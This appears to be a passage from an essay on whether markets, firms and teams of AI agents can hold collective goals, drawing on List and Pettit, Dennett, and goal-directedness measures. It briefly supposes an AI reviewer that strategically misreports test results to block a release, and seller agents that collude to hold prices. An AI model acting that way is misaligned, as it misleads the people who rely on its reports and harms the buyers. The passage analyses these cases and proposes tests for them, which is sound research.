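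Making the consumers more alike does not solve the problem. Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that the same thing can happen even if everyone has identical tastes and almost the same income. Differences between people can help. In Hildenbrand's 1983 model, if each higher income class contains a smaller share of the population, demand for every good falls as its price rises, and the equilibrium is unique and stable. Grandmont later obtained a similar result for widely scattered preferences. This result requires people to stay within their budgets, but not to choose well. A market can therefore be stable because its members differ, even if none of them is maximising anything.

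Jackson and Yariv similarly conclude in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a representative agent with the same kind of preferences as the population exists only if individual utility functions satisfy strong restrictions.

### Markets that nobody can exploit

A common argument in AI safety is that a capable system must act as if it maximises a utility function, because otherwise others could exploit it. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the same fruit and less money. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) uses markets as a counterexample. Traders accept only exchanges that leave them no worse off, so no series of exchanges can exploit the whole market in this way. Yet the market has no utility function over the goods, because the exchanges its traders will accept depend on how wealth is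 distributed among them.

When the first of Goeree's two traders owns 80% of everything, bread costs more than wine, so the two would give an outsider a tenth of a unit of wine for a tenth of a unit of bread. When the second trader owns 80%, wine costs more, and they would agree only to the reverse trade. The traders hold three units of each good between them in both cases, but the market "prefers" more bread in the first case and more wine in the second.

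Wentworth compares such a market to a committee in which every member has a veto. The committee can't rank some pairs of outcomes, and in those cases it keeps what it already has. For instance, the traders in a market will never spontaneously agree to redistribute their wealth, because somebody would lose.

Four years later, Wentworth took back part of this. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members of such a committee could do better by signing a contract. Suppose that John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John would veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

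Before any offers arrive, John and David could agree that John will allow the first swap and David the second. They may need a lottery to decide when each promise applies, so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They will then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits both. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that traders have an incentive to sign such contracts until the group behaves like a single utility maximiser.

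Nate Soares makes a similar case for side payments in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). Suppose Alice would lose one pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms in one deal, while in another Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first deal and Bob vetoes the second, although the two together would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob no worse off. If Alice promises Bob one of those peppers, both gain.

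These arguments give traders a reason to merge their interests, but traders may be unable to. They need contracts that will hold, a way to split the gains, and similar expectations about future offers. Wentworth and Lorell offer a sketch rather than a rigorous proof, and acknowledge several of these difficulties. In Soares's dialogue, the character based on Wentworth replies that the world is full of systems that nobody can exploit but that still pass up gains. Present-day markets fit that description. If their traders signed all the contracts that would benefit them, the market would look more like a firm.

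### What a firm has that a market lacks

Suppose the fishing crews form a company. It now has a budget, a plan for spending it, and a manager who can revise the plan. If a fine takes half the company's money, the manager will still try to fill the same orders, perhaps by borrowing or selling a boat. By contrast, when the government took wealth from the richer of Goeree's traders, nobody tried to keep the old weighted sum at its maximum.

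A firm can also fail by its own standards. If the manager buys a boat that loses money, the firm has fallen short of its plan, and the manager can sell the boat and try something else. If many separate crews buy boats that lose money, each crew has made a mistake, but the market has no common plan to fall short of.

The owners of a firm can change its goal on purpose. If they decide to give up fishing and run harbour tours, the staff will get new tasks. A board still needs some way to turn its members' conflicting opinions into one decision, but it has the authority to decide. Nobody in the harbour market has that authority. The government can tax fish or limit the catch, but the traders will respond in their own ways and for their own reasons.

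The contrast between markets and organisations is a matter of degree. Hayek observed that the head of a large organisation has to rely on general rules, because people further down know things that the head does not. Some markets also have an operator. For example, the company that runs an online marketplace may change the rules to collect more fees. Traders may then say that "the market" wants them to sell more, although the plan behind the change is the operator's.

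### When the traders are AI agents

Much of this still holds when the traders are AI agents. An agent that buys fish for a restaurant spends the restaurant's money, so its weight in Negishi's sum still depends on a budget. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2025) discuss giving every user's agent the same starting budget in a virtual currency, so that rich users' agents could not simply outbid the rest. This would be like moving Goeree's traders from 80/20 to 50/50, with the market's designers choosing the new weights. Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", in which designers set up markets to steer agents towards a collective goal. That goal would be the designers' purpose for the market, and the agents might or might not serve it.

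AI agents may also shop too badly for Negishi's theorem to apply. For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search for suitable businesses worked perfectly. Results got much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a good offer. This bias is in the individual agents, so correcting it in each of them should stop businesses racing to reply, even if the race makes speed look like the market's goal.

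Similarity between agents could make a market less stable. Kirman explains that some people's demand jumps when the price crosses a threshold, and that total demand stays smooth if the thresholds differ. If thousands of restaurants use the same model that treats any price above £30 as too high, they may all stop buying at once. Strong reactions are also a risk. If the harbour price moves each day by seven tenths of the excess demand instead of one tenth, a price of £36 drops to £23.40, rises to £37.26, and the swings keep growing. With traders like these, the market would lose even its thermostat-like goal.

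A group of agents within a market could acquire a goal more easily than the whole market could. If the supply formula reflects the crews' costs, the crews would together earn the most by selling 30 crates at £35 each. Their agents might hold the price at £35 and restore it whenever one of them undercut the others. The sellers' agents as a group would then have a goal by the test of persistence, and the buyers' agents would be working against it.

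AI agents might also make binding agreements more easily than people do, for example by showing one another their instructions or committing themselves in code. If Wentworth, Lorell and Soares are right, a market of such agents could gradually turn into a single agent. An investigator could test for this by moving money from one agent to another. In an ordinary market, this changes prices and purchases, as it did for bread and wine. Agents that have pooled their interests should go on buying the same things for the same recipients, because they now follow one plan with one budget. The recipients matter because total purchases will also stay the same if all the agents would spend an extra pound in the same way, even if they have never made an agreement.

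## Groups that form judgements of their own

A firm, unlike a market, has a plan of its own. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit go further and argue that some organised groups are literally agents, with beliefs and goals that can differ from those of every member.

### What a robot and a firm have in common

List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) starts with a simple robot that moves about among some cylinders and sets upright any that have fallen over. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent, and the robot meets them all:

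- It has *representations*, which encode how things are. One of the robot's might encode that the cylinder on its left has fallen.
- It has *motivations*, which encode how it would like things to be. The robot's encode that cylinders should be upright.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of its motivations and in line with its representations.

These conditions are easy to meet, and a thermostat probably meets them. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) quotes the book's requirement that an agent intervene "whenever that environment fails to match a motivating specification", and points out that many AI systems qualify immediately.

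Still, the conditions go beyond persistence and plasticity by distinguishing an agent's goals from its representations of the world. On List and Pettit's account, Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole has an ordinary goal but mistakenly represents the hole as containing a mouse.

A firm can meet the same conditions. Its accounts and reports represent its situation, its business plan sets out what it is trying to achieve, and its staff act on both. People who happen to be walking down a street do not form an agent, and List also excludes workers on strike. The strikers act together and may share an intention, but the agents are still the individual workers.

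### Three reviewers and one release

A group's beliefs have to come from its members, and voting is the obvious method. Suppose the company replaces the coding team's reviewer with three AI reviewers, A, B and C. The team may release code if and only if it passes the tests and stays within the scope of the company's request. Both conditions can require judgement, since a test may fail only occasionally and the request may be vague.

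| | Passes the tests? | Within scope? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not. Most reviewers say the code meets the first requirement for release, most say it meets the second, and most say the team should not release it.

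*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable.

If the reviewers count only their votes on release, the code is not released. The team then can't give a reason, because one majority found that the code passed the tests and another found that it stayed within its scope. The reviewers could instead vote on each requirement and release the code if it meets both. The team would then release the code and could explain why, although two of its three members would have rejected it.

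A group can even reach a conclusion that all of its members reject. List and Pettit describe three employees voting on whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each rejects a different one of the three reasons to do it, so a majority accepts each reason. Similarly, if the code must also have adequate documentation, each reviewer might find a different fault. Every requirement then passes by two votes to one, and the team releases code that none of its reviewers would have released. A company might well prefer a less consistent team that stopped when all of its reviewers objected.

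Pettit argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group that declares purposes will run into the dilemma sooner or later. On his view, the reviewers could not avoid it indefinitely by voting on releases without discussing reasons. One reason is that past decisions accumulate and can conflict with new ones. In List and Pettit's example, a political party promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the members vote on each question separately, the party may end up with three popular promises that it cannot keep together.

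### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns any rule that turns the members' judgements into judgements of the group. They ask the rule to satisfy three conditions:

1. *Universal domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of judgements, provided that each member's own judgements are rational.
2. *Anonymity.* It makes no difference which member holds which set of judgements.
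3. *Systematicity.* The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

They also want the group's judgements to be as rational as the members'. The judgements should be *complete*, so that for each proposition the group accepts either it or its negation, and *consistent*, so that the group never accepts both. They should also be *deductively closed*, so that the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.

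No rule can do all this for a group of two or more people who have to judge two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

The three reviewers' votes are enough to prove the result for a group of three. Under anonymity and systematicity, the team's acceptance of a proposition depends only on how many reviewers support it, and in the same way for every proposition. The statements "it passes the tests", "it is within scope" and "it does not meet both requirements" each have two supporters, so the team must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the code meets both requirements, which implies that the code passes the tests, a statement the team did not accept. This holds whether the rule requires one vote, two or three, and similar patterns exist for every larger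 group. For a group of two, it is enough that one reviewer votes yes on both requirements and the other votes no on both.

So to be rational, a group has to give something up, and List and Pettit go through the options. Members' views may converge until their disagreements no longer cause the problem, which relaxes universal domain. AI reviewers that are copies of one model may converge readily, but they may also share the same mistakes. The group may give one member the authority to decide, which violates anonymity. It may give some questions priority, as the reviewers do when they vote on the two requirements and derive the rest, which violates systematicity. Or it may leave some questions open, but that doesn't help much if it must decide whether to release the code.

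### Attitudes that no vote settles

List and Pettit conclude from this that the members' opinions on a question do not always determine the group's attitude on it. Suppose the reviewers decide by voting on each requirement, and that C changes its mind on both and now agrees with B that the code passes the tests but is out of scope. The opinions on release are the same as before, with A in favour and B and C against. But now only A thinks the code is within scope, so the team does not release it. The team has made opposite decisions in the two cases, even though each member's opinion about release was the same in both.

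The members' judgements on release therefore do not by themselves determine the team's judgement on release. List still accepts that the members' attitudes determine the group's attitudes, but *holistically*, meaning that the team's judgement on one question may depend on what its members think about others.

This holds for only some ways of organising a group. Suppose the team answers yes to a question only if all three reviewers do, and otherwise answers no. All the reviewers favour release exactly when all of them accept both requirements, so this team never contradicts itself. It violates systematicity, because a yes takes three votes and a no takes one, but its judgement on release depends only on its members' judgements on release. Many companies would be happy with a rule that gives every reviewer a veto. In *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2009) identify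 the sets of propositions for which a group can judge each proposition separately without giving anyone such a veto.

The theorem shows that a rational group may have attitudes its members lack, and that some groups need such attitudes, but not that every rational group has them.

### Does the voting rule explain everything?

A sceptic will say that we don't need to talk about what the team thinks, because anyone who knows the rule and how each reviewer answers the two questions can predict every release.

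List replies that if we can't explain what something does without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it really has that property. We believe in gravity for the same reason. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations did the same for the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. List therefore thinks we should provisionally accept that firms and states are agents.

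The three reviewers are a weak example for this argument, because the sceptic can explain a single decision briefly and completely. A program could also use the same rule to combine three strangers' answers to a questionnaire. Its verdicts would depend holistically on their answers, but nobody would think that the strangers had become an agent. Holistic dependence is therefore not enough for a group to have a goal. It isn't necessary either, since a team whose members all agree can pursue a goal effectively.

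The two explanations predict different behaviour when the team's members change. Suppose the team has judged that changes to the login page are within scope, and the company then replaces B and C with reviewers that would judge them out of scope. If only the rule and the present members matter, the next change to the login page will go to a fresh vote and fail. If the team has a view of its own, the new reviewers will treat the question as settled unless someone gives them a reason to reopen it. The sceptic can add the team's records, and its habit of following them, to the explanation, but the explanation then describes how the group is organised, and little disagreement remains.

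Lars Moen, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, raises a better objection in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023). He argues that List and Pettit overlook how members act strategically. Reviewer B thinks the code is out of scope and can see that the team is about to release it. To prevent this, B votes that the code fails the tests, despite believing that it passes. Only A then votes that it passes, so the team does not release it. The team has recorded that the code fails the tests, although two of its three reviewers think otherwise. If we treat this record as the team's belief and look for the evidence that led to it, we will not find any. To explain the record, we need to know what B wanted. In an earlier paper, Moen concludes that when groups form false beliefs in this way, treating them as agents does not help us explain or predict what they do.

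This is a serious problem for committees of people, who usually care about the outcome. It would be just as serious for AI reviewers that have a stake in the decision, for example because their training rewarded them for blocking faulty releases. An investigator can check for this by asking copies of each reviewer the same questions when the answers won't affect the release. If B passes the code in that setting but fails it when its answer counts, the explanation of the team's decision has to start with B's own stake in it. If the answers stay the same, Moen's objection doesn't apply to this team.

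### Useful fictions

*Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) disputes the claim that group agents are real. On the fictionalist view, statements about what a team believes may be useful without being literally true, like statements about the average family and its 1.9 children.

The dispute is older than AI, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) traces part of it to the philosopher Peter French. French argued in 1979 that a corporation's organisation chart and decision-making rules turn the acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation. Manuel Velasquez objected that a corporation only carries out what its members intend. In his later terms, people have *intrinsic* intentions because they have conscious minds, while a corporation has only "as-if" intentions, either because it resembles a person in some respects or because a court has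 decided to treat it like one.

Velasquez's distinction between real and as-if intentions doesn't easily separate a team of AI agents from its members. If only conscious beings really have intentions, and the agents that write and review the code are not conscious, then they too have only as-if intentions. Anyone who says that a single AI agent has the goal of fixing a bug therefore needs some other reason for refusing to say the same of a team.

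Whether group agents are real also matters less for controlling them than for deciding whom to blame. List thinks that if we can predict something by treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one, whereas Dennett thinks being predictable in this way is all there is to being an agent. A fictionalist can make the same predictions and call them useful without believing that the group is really an agent. All three would want to know whether a team will look for another route when someone blocks its release, and they could find out with the same experiment.

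### Collective goals without a group mind

A goal may belong to more than one member of a group even if the group is not itself an agent. In *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) call this weaker notion a *collective goal*. "The leaves fell from the tree" describes something that each leaf did, while "the leaves blocked the drain" describes something that they did only together. Similarly, a statement that several actions have a goal can be about each action or about all of them together. If someone drops one cigarette end into a drain every day in order to block it, the actions together have the goal of blocking the drain, but no single one is meant to do so.

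An outcome is a collective goal of several agents' actions if some state, structure or situation helps to coordinate all those actions in a way that would normally make the outcome more likely. This may be a shared intention in people, or scent marks and patterns of behaviour in ants that farm a fungus. Butterfill and Sinigaglia do not specify what the coordinating structure must be, because they want researchers to be able to identify a goal before looking for the mechanism.

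They use two bear hunts to illustrate the difference that coordination makes. In one, hunters from villages on opposite sides of a mountain track the same bear without knowing of each other, and happen to shoot at the same moment. In the other, two friends hide in a tree together and shoot when the bear appears. In both cases, each hunter wants the bear dead, and neither shot alone would have killed it. But only the friends coordinate, so only their actions have the bear's death as a collective goal.

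Some people who heard this example thought that the villagers were acting together too, and others thought that the friends needed something more, such as a commitment to each other. Butterfill and Sinigaglia accept that their account is incomplete. It was also meant to explain what acting together is, not what makes a group an agent. They attribute goals to actions to avoid claiming that an ant has goals.

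This modesty is useful for AI teams. If the jobs on the coders' task board add up to a new payment system, building that system is a collective goal of the coders' actions, even if no coder knows about it. Such a goal is very different from the cases that worry people, because nothing in the team has to respond if it fails. The board may go on handing out jobs after the company has cancelled the payment system, as perhaps no part of the team represents the system or notices that it is no longer wanted. The definition may even fit the harbour market, where the price coordinates buyers and crews in a way that normally helps supply match demand. A collective goal is therefore a reason to look for the structure that coordinates the actions, which a company can often simply change.

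### Automated firms

List sees group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence. An agent can run on biological hardware, as an animal does, or electronic hardware, as a robot does. A firm runs on social hardware, meaning people and the rules that connect them. A team of AI agents combines electronic and social hardware, because it is a social arrangement with electronic members.

The impossibility theorem applies directly to a team of AI agents, because the team consists of its members just as a court consists of its judges. List acknowledges that no such theorem supports the claim that a single AI system is an agent distinct from its designers. None is needed, because the designers only cause the system to be as it is and are not part of it.

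In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues suggest that AI agents with roughly human-level general ability could form group agents, "such as fully automated corporations", whose representations and motivations might be distinct from those of their members. Such a firm might solve problems that are too hard for any one of its agents. People could design it, or it could emerge from a market in AI services. Genewein and colleagues stress that researchers understand such emergence poorly.

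They also expect AI firms to differ from human ones in two ways that affect how distinct a firm's attitudes are from its members'. The agents might be copies of a single model, and an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the firm would need fewer layers of management. Copies may agree so often that the discursive dilemma seldom arises, and it cannot arise if the chief executive decides everything. Either firm could still be a group agent by List's three conditions, but it would tend to want what its members or its chief executive want. A firm whose specialised departments each settle a different question is more likely to reach conclusions that none of its members hold. Checking every agent could miss the most important facts about such a firm, though it would reveal a good deal about a firm made up of copies or run entirely by its chief executive.

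### What an AI team would need

The coding team's members can already act, so the question is what would give the team its own representations and motivations and keep them consistent.

*A shared memory* could hold the team's representations. For example, the team might keep a file of facts about the program, which every agent reads before starting work. The file holds the team's representations only if the team both relies on it and corrects it. To test this, an investigator could add a false entry to the file in some copies of the team, such as that the login page is broken. If the representations are working, the planner will assign someone to repair the page, the coder who finds nothing wrong will correct the entry, and the other agents will stop basing their plans on it.

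*A common record of commitments* could hold the team's motivations. The record might include a commitment to support an old version of the program until June. To see whether the commitment belongs to the team, the investigator could replace the agents one at a time and give each newcomer access to the record but no other instruction on the subject. If a team with no original members still supports the old version in May, and finds a new way to do so when the usual one fails, what the original members wanted will not explain its behaviour. The commitment could be the team's goal even if the company wrote it, since the robot did not choose to care about cylinders either. But a team that can add its own commitments is harder to predict from its instructions.

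*A revision procedure* would keep the record consistent. Suppose the record commits the team to releasing an update on Friday and to testing every update fully, but the tests will take until Monday. Without a way to settle the conflict, one agent may release the update while another tries to withdraw it. The discursive dilemma shows that such conflicts can occur even if every agent is rational and votes on every entry. The procedure could be a vote on priorities, a set of vetoes, or an agent with the authority to decide.

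A group can have some of these features without the rest. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) discusses AI agents that were meant to work separately but began to communicate. They developed a shared record, roles and commitments that outlasted individual agents, and some agents treated the group's expectations as reasons to act. But the group's membership changed and it had no unified procedure for making decisions, and Grinbaum describes it as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

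It is not obvious how a group like that could take the remaining step. In Pettit's theory, a set of individuals becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling because it is hard to see how they could undertake anything as a group unless they were already an agent. A company that sets up an AI team can avoid the puzzle by giving the team a procedure for reasoning as a group. In an unplanned group, the procedure might develop from habit. One agent might notice that two commitments conflict and propose dropping the older one, and others might copy the solution when they meet similar conflicts. After enough repetitions, the group would have a rule for revising its commitments without any agent having established it, and newcomers would learn the rule from the record.

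## Goals as predictive models

An observer can treat a group of AI agents as one rational agent with a goal, predict what such an agent would do next, and check whether the group does it. This requires no record of the group's commitments and no access to the inner workings of its members. On one influential view, any system that can be predicted well enough this way has a goal, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has one. Computer scientists have recently developed measures based on this idea, some of which apply to groups.

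### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* towards an alarm clock works out from its parts and the laws of physics when it will ring. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the clock works as its makers intended and just reads the dial. Someone who takes the *intentional stance*, as we usually do towards people, assumes that the thing is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly.

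The intentional stance is useful when the physical and design stances take too much work. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move from the state of its circuits, but a decent player can narrow the legal moves down to a few reasonable ones. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who knows physics perfectly but does not think of people as having beliefs. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is bringing the boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle of wine. To make the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate the car's every movement, including the braking that prevents a crash five miles away.

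Dennett holds that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals reliably predicts much of its behaviour. On this view, the system doesn't need to represent its goal explicitly, and a group can have a goal by the same test as a person.

A thermostat also passes the test, but barely. Dennett allows it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but notes that they have little content. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. If we enabled it to detect shivering occupants, use some knowledge of geography and shop for cheap fuel, each addition would leave fewer other jobs it could do and make its goal more definite. Similarly, a script that keeps a number near fifty has a very indefinite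 goal because the number could stand for anything, while a coding team that reads bug reports, reassigns work and splits its changes to suit the reviewer is much harder to interpret as doing something else.

### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

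This requires a model of what pursuing the goal looks like. The model should allow for mistakes, since a clumsy agent can have a goal too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that the system could achieve, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) The model then assumes nothing about the system except what its goal is and how well it does. For a single decision, it gives option d in situation s the probability

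P_β(d | s) = exp(β·u(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·u(d′, s)).

Here u is the expected utility of an option, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β represents how strongly the system favours better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is very large it almost always chooses the best option. The score is

MEG = max over β of E[log₂ P_β(d | s) − log₂(1/n)],

where n is the number of options and E is the average over the situations the system meets and the choices it makes. For a series of decisions, the terms add up, and the utility of each option has to take later decisions into account. Logarithms to base 2 give the score in bits.

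Suppose that each morning the coding team either breaks its work into small jobs, which raises the number of merges, or leaves it in large ones, which lowers the number. Our hypothesis is that the team wants to stay near fifty. We give a choice a utility of 1 if it moves the count towards fifty and 0 if it moves the count away. If the team makes the better choice 90% of the time, the best-fitting β satisfies

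exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1) = 0.9,

so β is about 2.2. The average log-probability of the team's choices under this model is

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.469.

Under random choice it is log₂ 0.5 = −1. The team's score is the difference, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per decision.

| How often the team makes the better choice | Score per decision |
|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.029 bits |
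| 80% | 0.278 bits |
| 90% | 0.531 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

The score can be read as an amount of evidence. If the team makes the better choice on eighteen of twenty days, this record is about 1,570 times as likely to come from a team that pursues fifty merges with 90% accuracy as from one that chooses at random.

A team that makes the *worse* choice 90% of the time also scores 0.531 bits, because β can be negative. Its choices are equally predictable, but it acts as if it were avoiding fifty. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a team's score a minus sign. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal that its choices cannot affect.

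An investigator who does not know the goal can try many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. This works only if the candidates predict different choices in at least some situations. For example, a team that wants fifty merges and a team that wants eighty will both choose small jobs after thirty merges, but they will choose differently after sixty-five.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated grid where an agent tries to reach a corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching the region fell, although the agent still acted optimally. Reaching an easy goal is little evidence of pursuing it, because many aimless agents would reach it too. When they let the program search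 for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one they had given it fitted its behaviour better.

A system can score high without having the goal, because the score covers only the situations that arose. Suppose the merge count is below fifty every day for a month and the team always chooses small jobs. The team scores a full bit per decision, but so would a team that chooses small jobs out of habit and would keep choosing them at a hundred merges a day. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing a system's circumstances might separate true goals from spurious ones.

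### Matching two models of a group

A team's high score also doesn't show whether the goal belongs to the team or to its members, because a team of coders with identical private goals may score well as a group. Jørgensen and colleagues address both problems by comparing a detailed model that contains every member with a simpler model in which the group is one agent. Their work also addresses part of what the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit calls hierarchical agency, the relation between agents and the larger agents they compose.

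Both models are *causal games*, which are diagrams of decisions, chance events and utilities, with arrows for causal influence. Each variable has a rule. A chance event's rule gives the probability of each outcome, and a decision's rule, called a *policy*, specifies what the agent does in each situation it can observe. A decision belongs to an agent if, for some utility function, the decision's policy is always a rational response to the other rules. In the simplest version, a policy is rational if no other policy would do better with everything else fixed.

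The comparison has four steps:

1. Match each variable in the simpler model with one or more variables in the detailed model. Some detailed variables may have no counterpart.
2. Translate the values. For example, the coders' individual merges might add up to the team's total.
3. Translate the interventions, so that a certain change in the members' rules counts as a certain change in the group's rules.
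4. Check that the two models agree.

For the last step, let V be the detailed variables and V* the simple ones. Let τ be the translation of values, ω the translation of interventions and y any intervention that has a translation. The models agree if

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y)).

We can intervene in the detailed model and summarise the result, or we can translate the intervention into the simpler model and run that. Both routes must give the same probabilities, including when nobody intervenes.

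The actor–critic program, in which a critic predicts rewards and an actor follows its predictions, passes this test. Suppose it controls the vent of a greenhouse. The greenhouse ends up cool 60% of the time if the vent is open and 30% of the time if it is shut. The program receives a reward with probability 0.8 when the greenhouse is cool and 0.2 when it is warm. An accurate critic will predict

open: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56
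shut: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38,

so the actor opens the vent. If the owner switches to orchids and reverses the rewards, the predictions become 0.44 and 0.62, and the actor shuts it.

Neither the actor nor the critic maximises reward on its own. If someone freezes the predictions at 0.56 and 0.38 and then reverses the rewards, the actor will keep opening the vent. But as long as the critic can adjust, the pair chooses whatever a single reward-maximising agent would choose. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for all possible probabilities. A program that always opened the vent would behave the same way as the pair until the owner switched to orchids.

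The simpler model has no variable for the critic, so it doesn't predict what happens when someone tampers with the critic. The claim that the pair pursues reward describes how the pair responds to changes in the greenhouse and the rewards, and it may be false for other changes.

### Shared goals and fixed habits

Two agents with the same goal can fail this test. Suppose two coders each choose between an old code library and a new one. Each receives 2 if both choose the new library, 1 if both choose the old one, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new library. But if both coders are using the old one, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may never switch. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game of this form to show that a pair with a shared goal is not always a collective agent. The pair does become one if each coder assumes the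 other will adapt, since both then pick the new library.

Their framework can also show that a group is an agent only in the trivial sense in which anything is. This happens when every member behind the group's decision has a fixed policy, meaning that it would do the same thing in the same situation however the rest of the system's rules changed. The group's policy is then fixed too. The proof assumes that every change in the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that the simpler model distinguishes all the situations that affect the group's decision. If a planner always assigns small jobs after failed tests and large jobs after complaints, but the simpler model records both as "trouble", the team may seem to change its policy when complaints have only become more common.

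This standard is stricter than persistence. A thermostat brings a room back to twenty degrees after someone opens a window. But if someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. It keeps following the same rule, so it is not an agent in the non-trivial sense.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could support safety schemes that depend on rivalry. In one such scheme, two AI systems debate so that each exposes the other's mistakes. The scheme would fail if the debaters came to act as one agent with some other goal. This theorem probably covers few debates, because capable debaters respond when the rules change. It is more useful for showing that a large collection of simple, fixed programs has not become an agent.

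### Five countries and a thousand citizens

To show how one might measure degrees of collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their countries should pollute. Each citizen's utility is

u = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. Citizens gain from their own country's industry, though less and less as it grows, and suffer from everyone's pollution. The researchers then lowered the citizens' values of a by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

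In the detailed model every citizen is a player, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. In the simpler model the only players are the five countries, each with a utility function of the same form and its own values A, B and D. Country c then pollutes

q_c = A_c/(2B_c) − (D_c/B_c)·Q.

For instance, suppose two countries both have A = 8, B = 1 and D = 0.5, so each pollutes 2 units. If a tax lowers the first country's A to 6, that country cuts its pollution to 1.25 units, and the second raises its own to 2.25 because the total is now lower. Someone who treats the countries as agents can predict this reaction without knowing anything about individual voters.

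A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers tested the resulting pollution predictions on 500 new cases and compared them with the prediction that pollution would not change.

| Voting rule | Error when predicting no change | Error when countries are agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
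| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, with payments that give them a reason to report honestly, and the country chooses the level that maximises their total utility. That total has the same form as a single citizen's utility, with the citizens' a, b and d summed to give A, B and D. The country is therefore exactly an agent by construction, so the 95.0% is mainly evidence that the network could learn the translation.

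The result for median voting, where the middle vote wins, is more informative because no such formula guarantees it. But the citizens' preferences all had the same form and came from fairly narrow ranges, which probably made the median voter a good stand-in for the country.

Under the third rule, a citizen chosen at random, the dictator, decides for the whole country. In any single decision, the country behaves exactly like an agent because it does what the dictator wants. But the network had no information about who the dictator was, so the country had no stable goal for it to detect. A team of AI agents that lets a random member decide each day would have the same problem, even if every decision made good sense to someone.

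Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. For example, they assumed that a tax changes A/B but not D/B, although they know this is true only for the first voting rule. They also did not compare their model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without treating anything as an agent. Such a network might have done just as well, so the figures show that countries can be modelled as agents, but not that this is the best way to predict them.

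### Descriptions that fit anything

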